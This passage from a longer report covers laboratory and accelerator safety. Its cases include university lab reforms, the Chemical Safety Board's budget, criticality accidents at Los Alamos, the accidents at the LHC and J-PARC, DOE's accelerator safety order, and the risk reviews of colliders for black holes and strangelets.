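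HAZOP also suits plants better than laboratories, because it needs a settled design and a research chemist may change the procedure every week. An industry chart that the Chemical Safety Board reproduced recommends HAZOP for pilot plants and routine operation but not for research and development. For research it recommends looser methods, including "what-if" analysis, in which people list questions about what might go wrong. At Texas Tech, the single question "what if we make more?" would have been enough if anyone had been required to ask it and take the answer to a professor. The Board also cited a university engineering laboratory that had taught its researchers to do HAZOPs, so the method may still suit some laboratories.

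ICI had used the method for nearly thirty years before OSHA required anything like it. The plant at Flixborough belonged to a different company, and no law at the time required companies to share or use such methods.

### What universities changed, and whether it helped

The ACS guide that the Board had asked for was first published in 2013 and finished in 2015. It describes several methods simple enough for a research group, including what-if analysis, checklists and breaking a job into steps. Since 2017 the society's journals have required authors to point out any significant new hazards in the work they publish. In January 2013 OSHA revised the laboratory standard's appendix to follow newer National Research Council advice that deals with explosives (Federal Register, 2013). The appendix is not binding, and OSHA did not change the clause on prior approval.

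Homeland Security moved faster than any of these bodies. Its 2011 agreements required the university research centres it funds to identify the hazards of their research, supervise students and have independent experts review their safety procedures. The Board thought other funders could have a similar influence, because professors can disregard an inspector more easily than the loss of a grant.

In 2014, Texas Tech started an online system for reporting near misses. The Chemical Safety Board (2015) judged that this met its recommendation and closed the recommendation. The Board was assessing whether the system existed, not whether injuries had fallen.

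There is little evidence on that point for any university. The Board had collected reports of 120 university laboratory incidents between 2001 and 2011, but no national system counted them, and nobody knew how many experiments had been done safely. Pike had the same problem with laboratory infections in the 1970s. Better reporting makes the figures even harder to interpret, because a laboratory that starts to record its near misses will appear to have more of them. Ménard and Trant reviewed research on academic laboratory safety in 2020 and found that the field was underdeveloped and lacked the data needed to tell whether attitudes and behaviour had changed.

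Serious accidents have continued. In March 2016 a tank of hydrogen and oxygen exploded at the University of Hawaii, and Thea Ekins-Coward, a postdoctoral researcher, lost an arm. She had recently told her supervisor about a small explosion in a smaller tank. The ACS guide was available by then, but universities were free to ignore it. The accident suggests that the lesson of Texas Tech about near misses had not reached every laboratory. One accident cannot show that the reforms failed, and they may have prevented others.

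### The Chemical Safety Board in 2026

The Board, which investigated Texas Tech, may close. Maui News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia's chemical disasters* puts the Board's budget at about $14 million and its staff at fewer than 50. The White House argues that the Board duplicates the work of OSHA and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Jordan Barab, a former OSHA official, replies that those agencies mainly check whether a company broke an existing rule, while the Board can look for causes that no rule covers. The Texas Tech case supports his argument, because an investigator who looked only for violations of the laboratory standard would have had nothing to report. The standard did not apply to the university and did not require anyone to evaluate explosive hazards.

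The Board has also criticised the administration's plan to loosen the EPA's rules on preventing chemical disasters, calling it "a significant step backwards".

On 26 May 2026 a tank at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, failed and released about 900,000 gallons of caustic liquid, killing 11 people. The Board is still investigating the cause. *Washington chemical tank was called unfit for service before deadly failure* (Rush, 2026) reports the Board's early finding that a contractor had inspected the tank in July 2025 and called it "not fit for continued service" unless the company corrected the problems. The contractor found the walls too thin again in October and February. The company did not make the recommended repairs or take the tank out of use. The contractor had assessed the hazard correctly ten months before the failure, but could only make recommendations, and the company decided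 whether to keep using the tank.

The deaths came while Congress was deciding the Board's budget. The administration had requested no money for the Board, and House Appropriations Committee Democrats listed $8 million in an early draft of the House bill, $6 million less than in 2026. Eight days after the tank failed, the committee added more than $5 million, an increase proposed by Rep. Marie Gluesenkamp Perez, a Democrat from Washington state, according to her office's *Gluesenkamp Perez Secures Full Funding for Federal Agency Investigating Mill Incident* (2026). The accident probably helped, but Congress might have restored the money anyway. The Trump White House had tried to abolish the Board in five earlier budget requests, and Congress had refused every time, according to Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding* (2026).

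The full-year bills were still unfinished by the end of November. Temporary funding for federal agencies was due to run out on 11 December, and Trapnell (2026) reported in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that senators expected another short extension.

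## Accelerators and critical assemblies: accidents to workers and machines

Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin died at Los Alamos within nine months of each other, after doing much the same experiment by hand. They were measuring how close a piece of plutonium was to criticality, the point at which a nuclear chain reaction sustains itself. Surrounding the metal with material that reflects neutrons back into it brings it closer to that point.

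A small share of the neutrons in a chain reaction emerge late, some by many seconds. While the reaction depends on these late neutrons, it grows slowly enough for a person to control. With slightly more reflector, it can grow without them, and the power multiplies in a fraction of a second. Anyone adding reflector by hand was working close to that limit.

### Two deaths at Los Alamos

On 21 August 1945, Daghlian was stacking tungsten carbide bricks around a plutonium sphere when one slipped onto the pile. The only other person there was a security guard, who did not see what happened. Daghlian took the stack apart by hand and died 25 days later.

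Malenfant (1996), in *Lessons Learned from Early Criticality Accidents*, mentions one new procedure after this death, a ban on doing hazardous experiments alone. In April 1946 the laboratory also moved the work to Pajarito Canyon, a site isolated enough that an accident would not irradiate other staff, but experimenters could still work with the plutonium by hand.

Slotin's accident happened at the new site on 21 May 1946. Alvin Graves, who planned to do experiments while Slotin was away, asked for a demonstration. Slotin first said he did not have the right materials. Then he remembered the plutonium cores in the room, which colleagues were preparing for that summer's bomb tests, and offered to do it "in about two minutes". Raemer Schreiber, one of those colleagues, joked that he would leave if it took two minutes but would stay if Slotin took half an hour. Two or three minutes after the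 start, Schreiber saw a blue flash and felt a wave of heat. Slotin threw off the upper shell of the reflector, which stopped the reaction, but he had already received a fatal dose. Seven other people were exposed to the radiation.

Experiments were still assembled by hand after Daghlian's death, partly because some were urgent. Paxton (1981), in *Thirty-Five Years at Pajarito Canyon Site*, recalls that staff continued to assemble "urgently required" experiments this way. But urgency explains the general practice better than it explains Slotin's accident, which happened during a training demonstration that could have waited.

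Before Daghlian's accident the laboratory already had two near misses and a crude example of how to keep people at a distance, so ignorance is not a good explanation either. Earlier in 1945 physicists had dropped a slug of uranium through a ring of uranium hydride by pulling a cord from behind a wall of concrete blocks. Two of these drops produced much larger bursts than intended, though nobody received a dangerous dose.

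The ban on working alone addressed a circumstance of Daghlian's accident, not its cause. A companion could call an ambulance but could not stop a burst that was over in tenths of a second. Schreiber thought none of the automatic safety devices he had seen at Los Alamos could have acted in time. He also admitted, in a report written a week after Slotin's accident and reproduced by Malenfant, that most of those present had known enough to object but that nobody had because they trusted Slotin's judgement.

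Schreiber also thought that Slotin had "nominally complied with" the existing rules, for instance by providing wedges to stop the shell from dropping. Later accounts generally say that Slotin had removed the wedges and was relying on the screwdriver. If so, Schreiber was too generous. Malenfant, writing fifty years later, blamed management for not requiring effective controls after either the 1945 bursts or Daghlian's death.

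Schreiber doubted that new rules alone would prevent more accidents. He wanted experimenters to send a detailed plan well in advance to several responsible people, any of whom could veto it. Observers would attend each new assembly to stop anything they thought hazardous. He also suggested moving people to other work as soon as they stopped being nervous.

The laboratory's deputy director suspended all assembly by hand until a building for remote assembly was ready. The building opened in April 1947, with its control room a quarter of a mile away. *A History of Critical Experiments at Pajarito Site* (Paxton, 1983) describes the rules that came with it. Management had to review and approve detailed procedures before any experiment, one person monitored safety, and any crew member could call a halt. The designers relied on gravity to pull the parts of an assembly apart in an emergency, since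 gravity cannot fail. *Technical Specifications for the Pajarito Site Critical Experiments Facility* (Paxton) records that by the 1970s two safety committees had also approved the operating limits.

Chain reactions continued to go out of control. Paxton's 1981 history lists two accidents with an assembly called Lady Godiva, the second of which ruined it, and six other unintended bursts of the kind that killed Slotin. Yet in 35 years radiation from these experiments did not kill or disable anyone. The accidents continued while people were kept at a distance, which is better evidence that a precaution worked than most fields have.

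### The hydrogen explosion at Cambridge

In the early hours of 5 July 1965, an explosion blew the roof off the experimental hall of the Cambridge Electron Accelerator in Massachusetts, which Harvard and MIT ran together. Staff were adding the first hydrogen to a new bubble chamber, a vessel of liquid hydrogen in which charged particles leave trails of bubbles. Physics Today's *Cambridge accelerator blast* put the damage at about $1 million and the number of injured at eight. One of them, a 19-year-old technician named Arthur Reid, died of burns and other injuries, according to The Harvard Crimson's *CEA Worker Dies From Blast Injuries*.

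The team had tested the chamber for leaks in June, but the procedure for cooling and filling it was new. Early findings suggested that 95 of the 100 gallons of hydrogen had vented safely and that gas in the filling system had exploded. The Harvard Crimson's *CEA to Abandon Bubble Chamber* later reported that most observers thought liquid hydrogen had spilled onto the floor. Later accounts trace the leak to a thin beryllium window that broke.

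The accelerator's managers decided for safety reasons not to put the chamber back in the hall, and by October they had given it up altogether (*CEA Will Give Up Bubble Chamber*, The Harvard Crimson, 1965).

The Cambridge explosion's effect on hydrogen safety elsewhere is harder to establish. A later design report from Fermilab, the national accelerator laboratory near Chicago, covers a chamber holding 30,000 litres of hydrogen, about eighty times as much as at Cambridge. It analyses separately how the vessel and its pipes, the piston, the seals and the optics could fail. The explosion may have encouraged this thoroughness, but the amount of hydrogen would have justified it anyway.

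### A faulty joint at the Large Hadron Collider

An electrical joint failed in the new Large Hadron Collider near Geneva on 19 September 2008, at a time when some people feared the collider could destroy the Earth. CERN, the European laboratory that built it, was testing the magnets in the last section of the ring, with no beam in the machine.

The magnets are superconducting, so they carry current without resistance as long as liquid helium, insulated by a vacuum jacket, keeps them extremely cold. When the current reached about 9,000 amps, a connection between two magnets developed some resistance, and the voltage across it rose to one volt. The joint should have produced almost no heat, but it was now producing about 9 kilowatts, as much as three electric kettles. The power supply shut off as designed, but within a second an electric arc had pierced the helium vessel.

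Helium rushed into the vacuum jacket. Relief valves opened but could not release it fast enough, and the pressure pushed some magnets hard enough to break their anchors in the concrete floor. CERN (2008) estimated that up to 29 magnets needed repair. CERN's *Incident in LHC sector 3-4* (2008) had predicted at least two months without operation, but the collider did not restart until November 2009.

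CERN's engineers had foreseen a helium leak and fitted relief valves, although the director general called the event "unforeseen". But they had underestimated the worst case. They later estimated that the helium had escaped about ten times as fast as the valves were designed to handle. The detectors for a magnet losing its superconductivity had worked, but the failure began in a connection between magnets. Thousands of similar connections in the other sections had passed their tests, which probably made this one seem safe.

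The repairs addressed both weaknesses. CERN planned to install about 2,000 crates of electronics and 160 km of cable to detect bad connections. It also planned more and larger relief valves, based on a revised worst case. Nobody had been in danger on 19 September, but the revised worst case also mattered for people who worked in the tunnels at other times. In January 2009 the director general therefore asked a task force to study their safety (Delille, Evrard and colleagues, 2009, *Task Force Report, Safety of Personnel in LHC underground areas*). An external committee then reviewed its report.

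### The radioactive leak at J-PARC

J-PARC, a Japanese accelerator centre in Tokai, sends protons into a small gold target to create other particles for experiments. The machine normally delivered 30 trillion protons over two seconds. On 23 May 2013, a faulty magnet power supply caused the machine to deliver 20 trillion in five thousandths of a second, about 250 times the normal rate. Part of the target melted and gave off radioactive material.

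Koseki and Naito (2014), in *Radioactive Material Leak at the Hadron Experimental Facility of J-PARC*, explain that neither the target's container nor the room around it was airtight, so radioactive material reached the hall where people were working. Fans then blew some of it outdoors. Japan Press Weekly's *33 people exposed to radiation at nuclear laboratory* (2013) gives the highest dose as 1.7 millisieverts, less than most people receive from natural sources in a year. It also reports that nobody had assessed the possibility of a leak.

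The staff's response made things worse. An alarm stopped the experiment at 11:55 a.m., but the researcher in charge decided there was no danger and restarted it 13 minutes later, according to The Japan Times' *J-PARC leak signals poor sense of crisis* (2013). J-PARC did not tell the nuclear regulator until the following evening. *Tests continued for 37 hours after radiation leak at neighboring lab* reports that a neighbouring laboratory that used the same accelerators kept running for 37 hours after the accident.

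A better response could have reduced the exposure but could not have saved the target. When the magnet's current deviated from its setting, the control system only displayed a warning. Even an automatic shutdown would have taken more than six milliseconds, and all the protons had arrived by then. The engineers cut the shutdown time to under one millisecond and limited the power supply to 120 amps. The magnet normally needed about 100 amps, but the supply had been able to deliver 340. Other planned changes included an airtight target container, a second barrier around the beam area, and filters on the exhaust.

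### Where the American accelerator order came from

The US Department of Energy (DOE) issued the first version of its accelerator safety order in November 1992 for mainly administrative reasons, not in response to any of these accidents. Accelerators make some materials radioactive, and DOE had broadened its definition of a nuclear facility so far that any facility with radioactive material might qualify. DOE's *Background (Bases and Rationale) for Guidance for an Accelerator Facility Safety Program* (1994) explains that officials wanted separate rules to keep accelerators from falling under the nuclear ones. A panel of accelerator experts from the laboratories listed their safety concerns, and DOE included some of these in the order.

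According to *Safety of Department of Energy accelerators* (1994), DOE's accelerator safety order was meant to make accelerators about as safe as reactors without equally rigid rules. The order already included the safety assessment, the operating envelope and readiness reviews. Accidents probably influenced it indirectly. An official history from DNFSB, the federal board that oversees safety at nuclear weapons sites, links DOE's wider nuclear reforms to the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Without stricter nuclear rules, accelerator laboratories would have had less reason to want safety rules of their own.

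The rule that a change reopens the review may have come later. It is not among the key requirements in the 1994 summary, but DOE's 2014 guide to the order has a section on it.

### Who reviews what, and who signs

Under the version that DOE approved in August 2026, the contractor that runs a laboratory does most of the work:

| Step | Who does it | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety assessment | The contractor | The contractor, which notifies DOE of revisions |
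| Safety envelope | The contractor drafts it | DOE's local manager, or a headquarters official if a credible accident could seriously affect people off the site |
| Readiness review | Reviewers independent enough for the task, whom the contractor arranges | The contractor, which informs DOE before the first beam and before routine operation |
| Review of a change or newly found hazard | The contractor | DOE, if the approved envelope does not adequately cover the hazard or the change would exceed its limits |

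At Jefferson Lab in Virginia, a major revision of the safety assessment needs a full new page of signatures within the contractor, while the head of the affected division can approve a minor one. The lab's *CEBAF-LERF Accelerator Safety Envelope* (2025) covers people as well as equipment, and its staffing requirements depend on how far along the machine the beam travels.

A laboratory that wants to double the intensity of the beam hitting a target must first check whether the existing shielding, limits and automatic shutdowns would still be adequate. If they would, and the beam stays within the envelope, the laboratory can go ahead without asking DOE. Otherwise it needs DOE's approval. The same rules apply to temporary changes.

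This system would have caught some, but not all, of the hazards behind the earlier accidents. DOE requires reviewers to consider how radioactive material could spread through the air, which should have revealed J-PARC's leaky rooms. But they would have foreseen the melted target only if they had imagined the whole beam arriving in five milliseconds. The order's mandatory controls are meant to protect workers, the public and the environment, so they would largely not cover damage to an empty tunnel like CERN's. A hydrogen explosion might come mainly under other safety programmes, although the assessment must consider whether it could set off an accelerator-specific hazard. DOE is strictest about accidental criticality, the hazard that killed Daghlian and Slotin. Any accelerator where it could happen needs a DOE-approved programme to prevent it, and the order allows no exemption.

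DOE now approves less than it used to. Moore (2023), in *Department of Energy (DOE) Order 420.2D, Safety of Accelerators, Implementation Plan Approval*, accepted Oak Ridge National Laboratory's plan for meeting the 2022 version. Under that version, the contractor had to satisfy DOE's local manager that the readiness review was thorough and independent, and needed DOE's approval to start. Since August, the contractor has only had to inform DOE. DOE still judges the hazards on paper when it approves the envelope, but it no longer has to confirm before start-up that the equipment and staff match the paperwork. Reviewers missed that kind of mismatch at Birmingham in 1978. An independent readiness review could still find one, but the contractor that wants to start the machine now decides whether the review was good enough. The 2022 order also required contractors to review their safety programmes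 at least every five years, whereas the new one requires this only "periodically".

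## Colliders and the fear of global catastrophe: reports written before switch-on

After the accidents at Los Alamos, CERN and J-PARC, people could investigate what happened and write new rules. If an experiment destroyed the Earth, nobody would be left to do so, and any protection would have to come from a review beforehand. Physicists have carried out such reviews for the first atomic bombs and for two colliders, machines that collide two beams of particles head-on.

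### Igniting the atmosphere

Before the first atomic bomb test in July 1945, physicists on the American bomb project asked whether an explosion could start a nuclear chain reaction in the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei release energy if they collide hard enough to react. If a bomb heated some air enough for these reactions to set off more in the air next to it, they could spread around the world.

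Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller compared how fast hot air would gain energy from these reactions with how fast it would lose energy as radiation. Where they did not know a number, they chose a pessimistic one, assuming for example that nitrogen nuclei would react whenever they collided with enough energy. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin shrank to less than a factor of three in extremely hot air, but no bomb then under consideration could have heated enough air to that temperature.

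The three physicists mentioned a "distant probability" that the burning might spread in some more complicated way, and they recommended further work. Their report was secret, so outsiders could not check it. The calculations came before the first test, but the report was written afterwards, in 1946, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

They did not estimate the probability of a catastrophe, but in 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported a figure from a conversation with Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders. Compton had apparently decided to stop if the chance of catastrophe was more than three in a million, and the calculated chance had come out slightly lower. The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, could not see how anyone could have calculated this. He asked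 Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem. Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

### What prompted the collider reviews

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven, on Long Island, was built to collide gold nuclei. In 1983, when it was still a proposal, Piet Hut and Martin Rees studied whether such a machine could trigger a cosmic disaster. They concluded that it could not, and few people outside physics noticed their study.

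The public alarm came in July 1999, when the collider was almost ready. *Scientific American* printed letters asking whether it might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it would not, but mentioned another possible disaster, which he called "not plausible". *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) recounts that the exchange led to a surge of media inquiries. The *Sunday Times* ran the headline "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth". *Scientific American* reported that Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, then asked a team of physicists to review the issue. The review was therefore a response to bad publicity rather than to an accident or a new discovery.

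Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, considered three possibilities:

- **A black hole** might form and swallow the Earth.
- **A vacuum bubble** might form if empty space is not in its most stable state. A violent collision could tip a tiny region into a more stable state, which would then spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path.
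- **A strangelet** might form. This is a hypothetical lump of matter that contains strange quarks as well as the two kinds of quark found in ordinary nuclei. If it was long-lived and negatively charged, it could attract nuclei and convert them, and keep growing until it had consumed the planet.

They saw "no reason to delay" the collider. Wilczek was one of the four authors, and another, Wit Busza, was preparing one of the collider's experiments.

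Blaizot, Iliopoulos and colleagues (2003) wrote a similar report on the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at the request of CERN's management. As switch-on approached, management commissioned an update, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues' *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008). The president of the CERN Council then wanted an independent opinion on the update.

| Review | Who asked for it | Who carried it out |
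|---|---|---|
| Brookhaven, 1999 | The laboratory's director | Four physicists from universities and a research institute |
| CERN, 2003 | CERN's management | Six physicists, one of them at CERN |
| CERN, 2008 | CERN's management | Five physicists, four of them at CERN |
| Check on the 2008 review | The president of the CERN Council | A panel of five, then the 20 outside scientists on CERN's Scientific Policy Committee |

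### Could the reviewers have stopped the machines?

None of these reviewers had the authority to stop an experiment. The Brookhaven physicists advised the director, and the US government authorised the experiments. At CERN the Council held the power, and each of its 20 member states had one vote. CERN Courier reports that the Scientific Policy Committee, which advised the Council, unanimously endorsed the 2008 findings.

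Two opponents of the LHC, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner, who had written one of the 1999 letters to *Scientific American*, sued in Hawaii to prevent it from starting, Physics World reported. A federal judge dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction. CERN is also immune from lawsuits in its host countries, Switzerland and France. Johnson (2009), a law professor, found in *The Black Hole Case* that no court had ruled on whether the collider was safe and that none seemed likely to.

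The timing also made it hard to reject the collider. CERN had decided to build the LHC in 1991, twelve years before the first safety report. The Council received the second report in June 2008, and the first beam circulated that September, nine days before the helium release. The reviews came before the hazard, but a finding of danger would have meant abandoning a finished machine that had cost billions.

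### The cosmic-ray argument

All the collider reviews relied partly on the fact that similar collisions already happen in nature. Cosmic rays are particles from space, and some hit the Earth with far more energy than a collider can give a particle. The LHC was designed to collide protons at 7 trillion electronvolts each. A cosmic ray needs about 14,000 times as much energy as one LHC proton to produce an equally violent collision with a proton at rest, because most of its energy goes into carrying the debris forward.

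Ellis and colleagues estimated how often this happens:

1. A cosmic ray with at least this much energy hits any given square centimetre of the Earth about once every 600,000 years.
2. The Earth's surface is about 5 × 10¹⁸ square centimetres, so roughly 250,000 of them hit the planet every second.
3. Over 4.5 billion years, that makes more than 3 × 10²² collisions.
4. The LHC's two main detectors expected about 2 × 10¹⁷ collisions between them over their planned lifetimes.

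By this estimate, cosmic rays have already produced the equivalent of about a hundred thousand LHC programmes on Earth and about a billion on the Sun, which has 10,000 times the surface area.

The argument is strongest for vacuum bubbles, because a bubble would spread no matter where it started or how fast it was moving. Hut and Rees estimated that about 10⁴⁷ collisions comparable to RHIC's had occurred in the part of the universe that could have affected us by now. RHIC was expected to produce about 2 × 10¹¹ in its lifetime. Jaffe and colleagues divided RHIC's total by Hut and Rees's estimate and concluded that the chance of RHIC starting a bubble was at most 2 in 10³⁶.

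A black hole or strangelet created when a cosmic ray hits a particle at rest would fly onward at close to the speed of light, and might pass through the Earth or break apart before it could do any damage. In a collider, the two beams meet head-on and their motions largely cancel, so a new particle could be left moving slowly enough for the Earth's gravity to trap it. The Earth's survival after so many cosmic-ray collisions is therefore weaker evidence that slow particles are safe than it may seem.

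### Strangelets and the Moon

The Brookhaven reviewers looked to the Moon for evidence about strangelets, since it has no atmosphere to shield it from cosmic rays. They estimated that cosmic-ray iron nuclei had struck iron on its surface about 10²⁸ times at energies matching those of an older, less powerful Brookhaven machine. These collisions had not turned the Moon into strange matter. But RHIC would use gold, which is much rarer than iron in cosmic rays, and a fast strangelet might have broken up in the lunar soil.

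Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, tried to avoid the problem of speed by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Some of these collisions would leave slow debris that would eventually drift into newly forming stars. If strangelets were dangerous, they would make those stars explode, and astronomers would see more explosions than they do. The three physicists calculated that the chance of a rapid disaster over ten years of RHIC was below 2 in 100 million.

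This argument also had a gap, because a strangelet might last long enough to cause harm at Brookhaven but decay before it reached a star. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, examined several ways in which the limits might not hold.

Jaffe and colleagues acknowledged such gaps in their revised report but said their case rested mainly on theory. A disaster would require strange matter to be stable, small lumps of it to last, those lumps to be negatively charged, and the collider to be able to make them. They considered each condition unlikely.

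RHIC later provided evidence on the last condition. The mix of particles it produced fitted a simple model of matter at about 1.6 trillion degrees, far too hot for strangelets to hold together. Ellis and colleagues compared making a strangelet in such a collision to making an ice cube in a furnace. This was good evidence about the LHC, but it came too late to inform the decision to start RHIC.

### The white-dwarf argument

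The case against dangerous black holes changed several times. In 1999 Jaffe and colleagues calculated that gravity between the colliding particles would be far too weak to form a black hole. Soon afterwards, physicists explored theories in which space has extra dimensions and gravity is much stronger at very short distances. In some of these theories, the LHC could make microscopic black holes.

According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the 2003 report relied on Hawking radiation, a process by which small black holes should evaporate almost immediately. Nearly all physicists accept that this happens, but nobody had observed it directly. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, therefore asked what would happen if small black holes did not evaporate.

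Stable black holes with an electric charge would be easy to rule out as a danger. Electric forces would slow them down inside the Earth and the Sun, so any that cosmic rays made would have been accumulating there for billions of years, and both bodies have survived. Neutral black holes are harder to rule out, because fast ones made by cosmic rays would pass straight through the Earth.

Giddings and Mangano dealt with these by considering how far the stronger gravity extends before ordinary gravity takes over. They measured this "crossover" distance in ångströms, or ten-billionths of a metre:

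- If the distance is less than about 200 ångströms, a black hole trapped in the Earth would grow so slowly that the Sun would die first, even on the most pessimistic assumptions about growth.
- If the distance is more than about 15 ångströms, black holes made by cosmic rays would destroy white dwarfs. These are burnt-out stars, roughly the size of the Earth but far heavier, and dense enough to stop even a fast neutral black hole. Even with the slowest plausible growth, the stars would not survive long. Yet astronomers have observed white dwarfs more than a billion years old.

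The two ranges overlap, so every possible distance falls into at least one of them. Either the black holes are harmless for billions of years, or cosmic rays do not make them and the LHC will not either. The two physicists made a similar argument using neutron stars, which are denser still.

This was a great improvement on relying only on Hawking radiation, but the CERN Scientific Policy Committee's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents* set out its limits. The white-dwarf argument covers the LHC but would need more work to cover a much more powerful collider. The neutron-star argument could apply at higher energies, but it depended on properties of cosmic rays and neutrinos that scientists had yet to confirm.

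### How small a risk is small enough?

Jaffe and colleagues declined to say what chance of disaster would be acceptable. They had been less cautious in the first version of their report, where they said that some of their limits left "a comfortable margin of error", although one limit showed only that the chance of destroying the Earth was no greater than about 1 in 10,000. They removed such remarks after Kent criticised them. By then the US government had authorised the experiments, partly on the strength of the first version. Kent knew of no attempt to get them authorised again, and in April 2003 Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the first version.

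Kent multiplied the limits by the number of people who would die. With 6 billion people alive, a 2 in 100 million chance of killing everyone equals 120 expected deaths. The most cautious limit in the revised Brookhaven report, 1 in 100,000, equals 60,000. No government would approve a physics experiment that was certain to kill 120 members of the public, so Kent argued that these limits alone could not show that RHIC was safe.

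He then compared the limits with British rules on nuclear waste, which in effect allowed no yearly risk above one in a million of killing about five people. Applying the same standard to the death of everyone on Earth would require a yearly risk below about 10⁻¹⁵, or one in a million billion. Counting people who might live over the next billion years lowers that figure to about 10⁻²².

De Rújula called it "absurd" to multiply the risk limit by the world's population. The better reply is that the limit is an upper bound, not an estimate. The Moon's survival cannot rule out a risk of 1 in 100,000, but the actual risk may be far lower. Kent agreed that it might well be zero. He objected to people treating the limits as sufficient by themselves, and on that point he was right. It is less clear that anyone could ever show that the risk from a collider, or from anything else, is below 10⁻²².

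Kent also wanted the public to agree on an acceptable risk before a particular machine was under consideration, and wanted experts with no personal interest in the experiment to take part. Richard Posner, an American federal judge, made the related argument in *Catastrophe* (2004) that physicists who review a collider may depend on it for data, funding or their careers. He proposed a federal board that would review risky research and could forbid it.

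The membership of the reviews supports this concern. CERN's second group was less independent than its first, and Michelangelo Mangano co-wrote both the 2008 report and the paper it relied on most. But few people outside particle physics could have done the white-dwarf calculation, and the Scientific Policy Committee gave CERN a second opinion. The physicists also published their reasoning, which allowed Kent to find the weaknesses in the Brookhaven report. Outsiders could not have checked the reasoning of the American committee that reviewed virus experiments, because that committee was secret.

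### The problem of survivors

*How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) identified a different flaw in the cosmic-ray argument. Even if natural disasters destroyed most planets within 10,000 years, anyone alive would be on a planet that had survived. The Earth's long survival is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

Tegmark and Bostrom tried to estimate the danger without this bias. The other planets in the solar system have not turned into black holes or strange matter, and astronomers can see very old stars. A vacuum bubble needed a separate argument, because nobody could see one coming. If bubbles were common, regions of space would rarely last long, and most observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed fairly late, about 9 billion years after the Big Bang. They concluded that such natural disasters strike a given planet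 less than once in a billion years. They assumed that colliders are at least a thousand times less likely than nature to cause one, which gave a yearly risk below one in a trillion.

Kent, in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, pointed out that the date of the Earth's formation is not evidence of how often most kinds of disaster happen. An asteroid, for example, cannot destroy a planet that does not exist yet, so frequent asteroid strikes would not favour planets that formed early. Tegmark and Bostrom thanked Kent in the extended version of their paper, which uses the formation date only for vacuum bubbles. The reasoning is more plausible there because a bubble would also prevent later planets from forming. Kent also noted that the factor of a thousand depended on favourable assumptions about strangelets; under the most cautious assumptions, it was only ten.

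The white-dwarf argument largely avoids survivorship bias. If black holes had destroyed distant white dwarfs, people on Earth would still be here to notice that old ones were missing.

### What if the safety argument is wrong?

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that when a safety report gives a probability of disaster, it takes for granted that its own argument is sound. To include the possibility of a mistake, let X mean that the disaster happens and A mean that the argument is sound. A disaster must happen either with a sound argument or with a flawed one, and never both, so the two chances add up:

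P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The chance that two things are both true is the chance of one multiplied by the chance of the other given the first. Writing P(X|A) for the chance of disaster if the argument is sound, this gives:

**P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)**

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that it is flawed. If it is, there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster. Then:

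- The sound-argument part is 0.000000001 × 0.999, or about one in a billion.
- The flawed-argument part is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million.

The total risk is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported risk, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. Refining the calculation until it gave one in a trillion would barely change the total. Checking the argument for errors, or finding a second argument that does not share its assumptions, would help much more.

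A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw is plausible. Ord and colleagues cite research suggesting that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Biomedicine may be a poor guide to physics, but physicists make serious mistakes too. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. The bomb yielded 15 because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

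Ord and colleagues then considered the LHC. If society would accept an average of 1,000 deaths from the project, the probability that the safety argument is flawed and a disaster occurs must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If one in 10,000 safety arguments of this quality has a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified such a low figure, and recommended further study by a group that included people from outside physics.

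Some readers objected that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answered that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do so, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to be fatal. Physicists had at least described possible mechanisms for a collider catastrophe.

### The physicists' reply

Jaffe and colleagues had already warned in their report that "no limit is possible" if people may assume arbitrarily bad physics. They thought it reasonable to expect that the laws of nature would not break down in conditions only slightly different from those already explored.

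This affects the term in the formula that is hardest to estimate, the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. Even if a calculation about white dwarfs were wrong, black holes would be dangerous only if extra dimensions of the right kind existed and the black holes were stable, neutral and fast-growing. A figure well below 0.15% therefore seems reasonable. Ord and colleagues could answer that this argument might also contain a mistake, and that someone should have written it out and had it checked before the collider started.

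The LHC's defenders also had several layers of argument, which Ord and colleagues praised. If black holes do not emit Hawking radiation but can still lose their electric charge, the white-dwarf argument still applies. Relying on the same theory for two safety arguments is usually a weakness, since one error could defeat both, but here the overlap partly helps. Black holes would lose their charge by a process closely related to Hawking radiation, so if that theory is wrong, they would probably stay charged. Cosmic rays would then have filled the Earth and Sun with charged black holes long ago.

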